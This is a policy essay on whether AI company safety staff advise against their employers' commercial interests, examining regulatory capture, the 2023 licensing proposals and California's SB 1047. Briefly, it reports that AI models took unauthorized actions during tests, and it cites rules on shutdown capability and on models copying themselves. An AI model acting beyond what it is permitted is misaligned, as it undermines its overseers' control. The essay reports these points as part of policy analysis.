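# Do safety researchers at AI companies give advice that goes against their employers' commercial interests?

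## The question and how the evidence can answer it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their safety staff are the employees whose main work is to study or reduce the risks of those models. Since 2023 lawmakers have considered a series of rules for these companies, and safety staff have joined the debate through open letters and public statements. Safety staff know the technology well, but they work for the companies that the rules would bind, so an official who hears their advice has reason to ask whether it serves the employer's commercial interests or goes against them.

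### Why officials rely on company experts

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, including what data went into training, which safety problems came up during development, and how the models performed on internal tests (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Outsiders cannot get this information by repeating the work, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The leading companies also have in-house models that are more capable than any they offer the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of these models, which suggests that outsiders now learn little about them.

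Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave the government useful information that the company also had a commercial reason to publish. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) said that the model, which it had not released, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. No government agency could have run that test without the company's help. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the US government and that intelligence agencies were reacting to the news. The announcement also showed potential customers how strong the model was.

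Outside review reduces this dependence but does not end it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR worked partly from non-public material that Anthropic had chosen to share.

Government officials also lack expertise. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), agencies struggle to recruit machine learning specialists, and even a good specialist in government does not know how users behave or how a company weighs one risk against another. So officials ask the industry, where the large companies have an incentive to recommend standards that mirror their own practice. Dickinson, a law professor, opposes most technology-specific legislation, but people who want much more regulation describe the same problem.

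Some kinds of evidence come mainly from people outside the companies, though. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study counts cited sources, so it doesn't cover what companies tell officials in private briefings. Still, it suggests that officials need developers mostly for unpublished knowledge of particular models, since they can ask others about the research literature.

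### Staff advice, company position and commercial interest

Arguments about AI companies and regulation often confuse staff advice, company position and commercial interest. Staff advice is what safety employees recommend when they speak for themselves. The company position is what the developer says officially, through letters, testimony, lobbying or its press office. Commercial interest is whatever would raise the company's expected profit or value. Observers have to infer that interest from what a rule would cost and whom it would burden, because the company's own account of its interest is part of its position.

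A statement of a company's position is not staff advice, even when the speaker is an expert or sincerely believes it. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirming the Mythos briefing with the words "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff". Clark may believe this, but he was speaking for the company.

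An employee's advice can contradict the company's position and still serve its commercial interest. Suppose a state proposes that every AI developer pay for a yearly outside audit. A large developer opposes the bill because its executives distrust regulators, but one of its safety researchers testifies in favor. The researcher has publicly contradicted the employer, yet the testimony helps the employer's business if the audit would strain smaller rivals' budgets and barely affect its own.

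Now suppose a different bill would make developers pay for harm that their models cause. The company endorses it, perhaps because its founders believe in it, and so does the researcher. Outsiders see no disagreement, yet the researcher is recommending something that could cost the company a great deal. "Divergence" between staff and employer can therefore mean divergence from the company's position or from its commercial interest. Newspapers tend to notice the first, but the second matters more to an official deciding how far to trust the advice.

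Neither comparison is easy to make. A company may take a different position in public than it does with legislators. Citing press reports, Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) that many industry players who support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Commercial interest also depends on the time horizon. A testing requirement costs money this year, but it may pay for itself later if it prevents an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry. Reasonable people will disagree about how much that is worth, so a claim that a rule is "against the company's interest" is always an estimate.

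### Two views of what the companies and their staff want

One view is that safety staff want stricter rules than their employers do, because they work on what could go wrong and are not responsible for sales. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter in which they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They added that the companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about risks, and could not all be relied on to share it voluntarily. On this view, officials who want to know what the companies would rather not disclose should listen to their safety staff.

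The other view is that large developers welcome licensing and testing because such rules burden smaller rivals more. The rules can act as a moat, a lasting barrier that protects an established company from competitors. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes this argument for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons argues that government approval before release is expensive, and that Anthropic or OpenAI can afford it far more easily than a startup can. Lyons writes that economists were therefore less surprised than most people when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons does not doubt that Altman's safety concerns are genuine, but licensing could still benefit OpenAI.

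By the same reasoning, if licensing protects the large developers, a safety researcher who honestly recommends it is helping their employer. The two views are partly compatible, because a company might want a light license that keeps out competitors while its safety staff want a demanding one.

The second view draws on the theory of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. A rule that suits OpenAI and also protects the public would not qualify, and neither would a harmful rule that legislators wrote without industry pressure.

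Wei and colleagues also point out that most people who talk about capture in AI mean only Stigler's version, in which established firms back strict rules to keep newcomers out. Modern scholars also count lobbying that weakens rules, and this second form was the greater worry in the 17 expert interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024. Most experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that becomes weaker as sales grow. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because few companies can afford one anyway. None of the experts then worked at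 a company that develops general-purpose models, so their views on these companies' motives are informed guesses.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have no reason to make that claim. However, the count reflects what journalists chose to cover, and the researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

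### Why the kind of rule matters

Some costs, such as those of an audit, a license application or a compliance department, are roughly the same for every company, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. Dickinson gives the example of California's 2018 consumer privacy law: the state attorney general's office expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs, and the large technology companies lobbied to shape the bill rather than kill it. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), warns that AI licensing could consolidate market power among a handful of well-resourced companies. The brief adds that many of the same concerns apply to registration, disclosure and auditing.

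Legislators can reverse the effect with a revenue threshold, which exempts every company below a certain annual revenue. Only the large developers then pay, which gives their small rivals an advantage.

Liability, by contrast, can grow with a developer's reach. A developer whose model reaches hundreds of millions of people has more chances to cause harm than one with a few thousand users, and it has more money for plaintiffs to pursue. How large this exposure is in practice remains unclear because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, victims may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for it. But it is fairly clear that exposure rises with reach, so a liability shield, which protects developers from certain lawsuits if they meet set conditions, is most valuable to the companies with the most users.

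The table sets out what each view leads one to expect when a rule applies to large and small developers alike.

| Kind of rule | If safety staff want stricter rules than their employers | If large developers want rules as a moat |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Staff ask for it; companies resist or seek easy conditions | Companies ask for it; staff who agree are helping them |
| Mandatory testing or audits | Staff want outsiders to check the results; companies prefer to test themselves | Companies back requirements close to the tests they already run |
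| Transparency duties | Staff want more disclosure than companies now make | Companies accept duties they already meet; the moat is shallow |
| Liability | Staff want developers to pay for harm; companies oppose this or seek a shield | Companies oppose it or seek a shield |

In disputes over licensing, the company's behavior is more informative than its staff's. If a large developer fights a license it could easily afford, that is evidence against the moat theory, while staff support for the license fits either view. On liability, both views predict that the company will resist, so its resistance proves little, but an employee's call for more liability is hard to explain as a service to the employer.

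### Does profit pressure settle the matter?

Some critics of the companies think the intentions of founders and staff hardly matter. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that continues. Only investors and big technology companies can supply that much money, and they expect a return. A developer that gives up profit for caution risks losing its funding, and it loses customers to less cautious rivals. After some years, the companies still at the frontier are the ones that behave like any other profit-seeking firm, whatever their founders intended. Such a firm will oppose binding rules or shape them to suit itself. It will not keep paying a policy team to write proposals that hurt it, and employees can work out which recommendations are unwelcome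 without being told.

The argument is strongest when advice calls for outside constraints on the company. Technical safety work often benefits the company because customers want models that behave reliably. A researcher can therefore work on safety for years and first come into conflict with their employer when a legislator asks whether the government should be able to block a release.

The reply to the profit argument is that a company contains people with different aims, and competition affects what the company does more directly than what each employee thinks. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues warned against treating the industry as monolithic. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized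 actions by their models during tests, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. The companies seem to have conflicting aims rather than to be pursuing profit alone, although someone who accepts the profit argument would reply that the new models are what matters.

The profit argument can also fit any position a company takes on a rule, so it doesn't explain why the company took that position. If the company opposes the rule, critics can call that self-interest, and if it supports the rule, they can say it wants protection from competitors or good publicity. We can avoid this problem by estimating what the rule would cost the company before looking at what the company said about it.

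### Four questions for each dispute

This gives four questions to ask, in order, about any particular bill or proposal: what the rule required, who would have paid and whether the cost grew with the size of the company, what the company said, and what its staff said. The first two answers give an estimate of commercial interest, which can then be compared with the last two. The company's statements should be read alongside those of its trade associations, which Wei and colleagues found generally lobby against AI regulation, and which can do so while a member company sounds friendlier in its own name. It also matters which staff spoke. A petition signed by engineers and salespeople is not evidence about safety staff in particular, and a former employee has different things to lose from a current one.

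Public statements come from people who chose to speak. They may be more worried than their colleagues, or just freer to talk, and silence from the rest could mean agreement with the company, indifference or fear. Equity, hiring and limits on speech all affect who is left to speak and what they say. For example, five of the thirteen signers of the 2024 letter still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and four of those five withheld their names. Of the eight who had left, six signed openly. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, had declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

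## The 2023 licensing proposals and the argument that rules protect incumbents

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A license here means permission a developer must get before training or releasing a model. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Critics of licensing suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors.

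### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Each model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

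Altman wanted the burden of regulation to fall on the leading companies. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used in training, though he would prefer one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Startups, open-source projects and individual researchers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. He warned Senator Peter Welch against rules that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not.

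When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how the license would work, Altman said it was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI could therefore support licensing in 2023 without expecting it to delay any product it was then selling.

Altman was much vaguer about liability. Durbin asked what Congress should learn from Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. He replied that he did not yet know the right answer, and later told Senator Lindsey Graham that companies needed to bear clear responsibility. A detailed answer could have been expensive for a company with so many users.

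Senator Cory Booker raised the question of market power. Altman said he expected only a few companies to build the most capable models. He saw some benefit in that because regulators would have fewer developers to watch, but he wanted enough developers for consumers to have a choice.

The other witnesses' testimony only partly supports the idea that big companies want licenses and everyone else suffers from them. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, although IBM could easily have afforded a license. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs. But he also warned about regulatory capture, saying that Congress might impose so much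 paperwork that "only the big players can do it".

### What company employees proposed

Two months after Altman spoke for OpenAI, some of the company's employees helped write a much longer proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Its first page lists 24 authors and their affiliations. Four gave OpenAI, although one of them, Gillian Hadfield, also gave the University of Toronto. Two worked at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit, is listed under Harvard but did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI, according to a note in the paper. Three of the six lead authors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

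According to a note under the names, authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and being listed did not mean their organizations endorsed the paper. Readers could see from that page who employed the authors, but not whether any author held shares in an employer or what job each one did. The paper is therefore good evidence about what some company employees would sign, but weaker evidence about safety staff in particular.

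The proposal covers "frontier" models, which Anderljung and colleagues define as highly capable general-purpose models that could severely threaten public safety. They argue that ordinary product rules might fail because dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release.

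The authors then recommend that governments set up a process for writing safety standards, get better information about what developers are doing, and make sure that developers comply. The suggested standards include risk assessments before release, testing by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing only as a way to ensure compliance, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to fine. They write that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where other approaches look inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. They discuss requiring one license to release a model widely and another to develop it. The development license would be needed because thieves might steal a model before release and because companies use models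 internally whether or not they release them. It might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

The employees were slightly more cautious about licensing than their chief executive, who had put it first on his list. But they went further than the plan he gave Kennedy by suggesting legal protection for whistleblowers and a regulator with the power to inspect a company's premises. They also thought a developer should consider deleting a model whose severe risks it could not control, which could mean losing everything spent on training. The paper differed from OpenAI's position in some details, but both supported stricter rules.

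Anderljung and colleagues also anticipated the objection that soon followed. They warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses, and that a regulator dependent on private expertise might come to favor the industry. Their remedies included subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and input from universities and civil society before any of the proposals took effect.

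### How a safety rule can protect the companies it binds

The economic argument begins with Stigler's hypothesis, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that every industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. Stigler argued that a cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it, while control over entry avoids this problem. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. An AI license would also control entry, because no company could start developing frontier models without one.

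Industries can win such rules in a democracy because, as Dickinson explains, the benefits of a badly designed technology rule go to a few companies, which have good reason to lobby for it, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler's most famous claim, that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", was too strong. Stigler allowed for exceptions and described limits on what large firms can get. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest received 3.8%, because small firms had more political influence than their output would suggest. Legislators who exempt small AI developers are responding to the same kind of pressure.

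Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of Stigler's argument, in which a rule can make people safer and still favor large firms. US drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's because we can accept that a license might prevent a disaster and still ask who gains from it.

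Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains how such rules find support outside the industry. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations and expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove the costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists support because they want less drinking and bootleggers support because they want less competition. If the analogy is applied to AI, the safety researchers are the Baptists and their employers are the bootleggers.

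The comparison also suggests how to tell the two groups apart. Baptists would presumably want the police to arrest bootleggers too, and some safety staff might similarly ask for a requirement that their employer resists as too expensive.

The last step in the argument is that a company might support a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, contrasted this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company cuts its prices to drive rivals out. The price-cutter loses money on its own sales and needs enough savings to outlast its rivals, while a company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a company's cost of serving each customer and $3 to a competitor's. The competitor has to charge more or accept less profit. The first company can raise its own price by more than $1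 without losing customers, so it can gain from the rule even if it complains truthfully about the expense.

### The charge against AI licensing

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) used this reasoning against Anderljung and colleagues the same month their paper appeared. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning and publishes open-source software, and Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback in their paper. He noted that many of them had connections to OpenAI and Google, but his argument does not depend on their motives.

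Howard argues that under a licensing regime, any company that wanted to match the best existing model would first need permission. Those with permission would have the full model, while everyone else would use a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Full access lets researchers examine and alter a model directly and use it to build a better one, so the gap between the two groups would widen. The licensing board would also become an obvious target for regulatory capture, since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

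Howard thinks licensing would protect incumbents mainly through unequal access to AI models rather than compliance costs, so subsidies for small firms would not remove the advantage. He would regulate how people use AI, not its development, because he thinks a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues disagree about when use begins. Companies test models with outside workers and use them internally long before a public release, so a rule that applies only from release may come too late.

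The two sides also disagree, less openly, about how many companies a license would keep out. Howard thought training a competitive model would cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. At that price, a license could exclude many potential entrants. If training costs $1 billion or more, a license would add little to the barrier that the cost already creates, as one of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues argued.

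Other critics questioned the companies' motives more directly. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. The presidential adviser David Sacks later made the same accusation against Anthropic.

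Ng and LeCun also had interests at stake. Ng ran a fund that builds AI startups. Meta, LeCun's employer, released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a licensing requirement might have stopped those releases. LeCun's opposition to licensing therefore matched Meta's commercial interest as closely as support for licensing is said to match OpenAI's.

### A worked example

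How much a rule favors large companies depends on the way legislators write it. For example, a license could cost every developer, large or small, $10 million a year in tests, paperwork and staff. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue for three invented companies.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
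| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the smallest company gives up a fifth of its revenue, while the largest gives up very little. With an exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue, the smallest pays nothing, and the heaviest burden falls on a company that has just reached that threshold, which pays a share of its revenue a hundred times that of the largest. The rules would still protect the largest company somewhat, and that protection may be useful to it because a company with $500 million in revenue is usually a more serious rival than one with $50 million.

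Altman would have set the threshold by computing power or capability rather than revenue. That would exempt small models, but not necessarily small companies. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would still pay $10 million, or 20% of its revenue. But if it had spent $1 billion training that model, the $10 million would add only 1% to that cost.

So the fee alone is a weak barrier at the frontier, but delay could be a stronger one. A startup that waits six months for permission must keep paying for staff and computing with nothing new to sell, while an established company still has income from its existing products. An agency that could refuse permission altogether would be a bigger obstacle still, and this is the power that worried Howard.

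### What happened after the GDPR

No country has tried Altman's plan, so there are no data on AI licensing. The closest well-measured case is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began to enforce on May 25, 2018. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier for companies of every size.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. These vendors do jobs such as showing advertisements, counting visitors and hosting content. One week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU residents, with the average falling from about 14 per site to about 12. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration in the vendor market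 rose by 17%.

The measure of concentration was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares and so gives large companies extra weight. Four equal companies score 2,500, and two equal companies score 5,000. A vendor's share depended on how many websites used it, so the result does not measure revenue. The increase came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, and those that belonged to Google and Facebook gained relative share.

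Johnson and colleagues suggest two ways a privacy law could favor large vendors. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites that decide to use fewer vendors may keep the large ones because their products are better. The second would help large vendors even if compliance cost small ones nothing.

In a 2022 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues report that the changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. Because a moat is meant to be a lasting advantage, these results support the argument for advertising vendors and count against it for the rest of the market.

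The GDPR result applies best to an AI rule that has no exemptions and makes business customers nervous about their suppliers. Under such a rule, a bank might drop a small AI developer and keep Google, much as the websites did. The result applies less well to Altman's plan, which would have covered a handful of companies and exempted most small ones. The study also measures the law's effect on the market, not whether Google wanted the law, so it doesn't test the part of the moat argument that concerns what OpenAI wanted.

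### Does OpenAI's conduct fit?

Some of Altman's testimony does look like an attempt to protect OpenAI from competitors. He told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release, using outside experts and checking for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was already doing the kind of tests a license might require, while a less careful rival might have had to start doing them. Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which is relevant to his personal motives, but the company still had investors and a commercial interest.

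OpenAI's conduct in Europe is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out rivals. In June 2023 TIME reported, using documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's draft AI Act. The draft imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. In 2022 OpenAI had argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default. The text that the European Parliament later approved included some of OpenAI's suggested changes.

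A company that wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors would have had reason to accept those duties, since they would have applied to every competing general-purpose model. One could reply that OpenAI was small beside Google in 2022, so a costly rule might have helped Google and hurt OpenAI. But if so, OpenAI was not yet the kind of company that gains from such a barrier, only months before its chief executive asked for licensing.

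Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025 is stronger evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and described the testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier. OpenAI had far more customers and revenue to protect by then, so if it had wanted licensing in 2023 to keep out competitors, it should have wanted it more in 2025. Requiring permission before release would slow developers down at least a little, so Altman's new condition is hard to reconcile with his old proposal.

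Defenders of the moat theory can answer that the competition had changed. A US license would do little to stop a Chinese developer from releasing an open-weight model, and it might leave American companies waiting while foreign ones moved ahead. Altman had raised this concern in 2023, when he told Welch that regulation could let China "or somebody else" make faster progress. The answer is plausible, but it means that a license was never a very good moat for OpenAI, so the theory's defenders need another explanation for the 2023 request. Altman's position has also kept changing, and in 2026 he proposed a form of certification.

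A simpler explanation for most of this record is that OpenAI supported regulation when doing so cost it little and made it look responsible, and resisted regulation when that saved money. At a hearing in May 2023, Altman supported a rule for future models when there was no licensing bill for him to accept or reject. In Europe, a draft law would have imposed duties on products OpenAI already had, and the company lobbied to reduce them. That lobbying is the form of regulatory capture that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, in which companies get rules weakened. Sincere concern about safety could explain the 2023 testimony equally well, but it could explain the lobbying only if OpenAI believed the European draft was badly designed.

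The argument that rules protect incumbents is therefore more convincing about what a license could do than about why OpenAI asked for one. An official who heard the same request from OpenAI's employees in July 2023 could not have learned much from their agreement with the company, since OpenAI gave up little by supporting licenses and the employees were not risking a quarrel with it. Their paper had become more informative by 2025, because it still recommended government standards and inspections, and licenses for the most dangerous models, while their former or present employer was asking Congress not to slow it down.

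## California's SB 1047: the bill and the companies' positions

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them and take precautions against disasters. Unlike the licensing plan Altman had proposed at a Senate hearing, this bill could become law within the year, so the companies had to support it, oppose it or ask for changes. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

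### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing power for the adaptation. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing threshold, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that no model this advanced was yet known to exist.

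The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

The bill would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, all before training it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, which safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta, for example, would not have needed a way to switch off a copy of its open-weight model Llama on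 somebody else's computer.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer judged that risk itself and did not need a license or any other permission.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the state, and required cloud computing companies to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

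### Enforcement and who would have paid

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages or ask a court to order the company to stop or change what it was doing.

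A developer's liability would have depended largely on whether it had taken "reasonable care". The bill would have required courts to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If its rivals improved their safety practices, a developer would therefore have had to keep up or risk looking careless in court. It could not have used a contract to pass the liability on to its customers.

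Routine compliance would have cost companies of this size little. Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that its own safety policy, which resembled the protocols in the bill, was a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on a model. Liability would have been a larger and less predictable cost, and it would have grown with the developer's spending and reach. Small developers would have paid nothing directly. On these facts, the bill went against the commercial interest of every large developer, unless one expected it to prevent an accident that would hurt the whole industry.

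### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill on August 15, after months of complaints from the industry. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The most important change limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under the earlier version, the state could have sought penalties from a developer for a bad protocol even if nothing had gone wrong.

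Another amendment required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from causing a disaster, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause one. Such assurance is hard to give for a technology that behaves in unexpected ways. Reasonable care, the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents, requires only the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken.

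Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new office that would have overseen developers, and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency. Under the amended bill, false statements to the state no longer counted as perjury. The perjury provision had led some startup founders to say that programmers could go to jail. The amendments also removed a requirement that developers and cloud companies offer every customer the same prices.

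A few changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just send them to the state, and auditors had to follow binding regulations. The final bill also moved the start of audits to 2026, from 2028 in the June draft.

Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thought the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities or open-source developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic was the company with the most visible influence on the amendments.

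### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's letter of July 23 was headed "Support if amended". The company did not support the bill as written. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, and said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe good practice. Its leaders had spent months on the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic therefore wanted the law to rely on deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but they would decide what went into it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even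 if somebody else had misused the model.

In the letter, Anthropic defended this last step by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

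Under this plan, nobody could force a company to fix a poor protocol before a disaster. The threat of a lawsuit would also be a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters, which the bill was meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final bill.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
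| No state enforcement before harm, except over missing protocols, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Partly: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
| Courts to weigh the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| No uniform pricing rule | Yes |
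| No mention of perjury or criminal penalties | Yes |
| No deletion of a model as a penalty; secure storage instead | Partly: the bill stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
| Duties for those who adapt a model only above $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if that is more | Partly: $10 million |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | No |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | No: 72 hours |
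| Narrower whistleblower protection, without contractors | No, apart from simpler duties for contractors |
| No catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No |

Most of these requests would have reduced the bill's costs or risks for Anthropic. Dropping the identity checks would also have helped Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing and had invested in Anthropic, although Anthropic said its reason was that federal rules already required such checks. The exception was a proposal to strengthen the basis for suing Anthropic after a catastrophe. Anthropic made it while asking the state not to interfere with its protocol, but a company lobbying to protect its profits would be unlikely to propose more liability for itself.

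Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill on August 21. Anthropic (2024) described it as about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". It thought the burden looked feasible for companies like itself and that smaller ones would be largely exempt.

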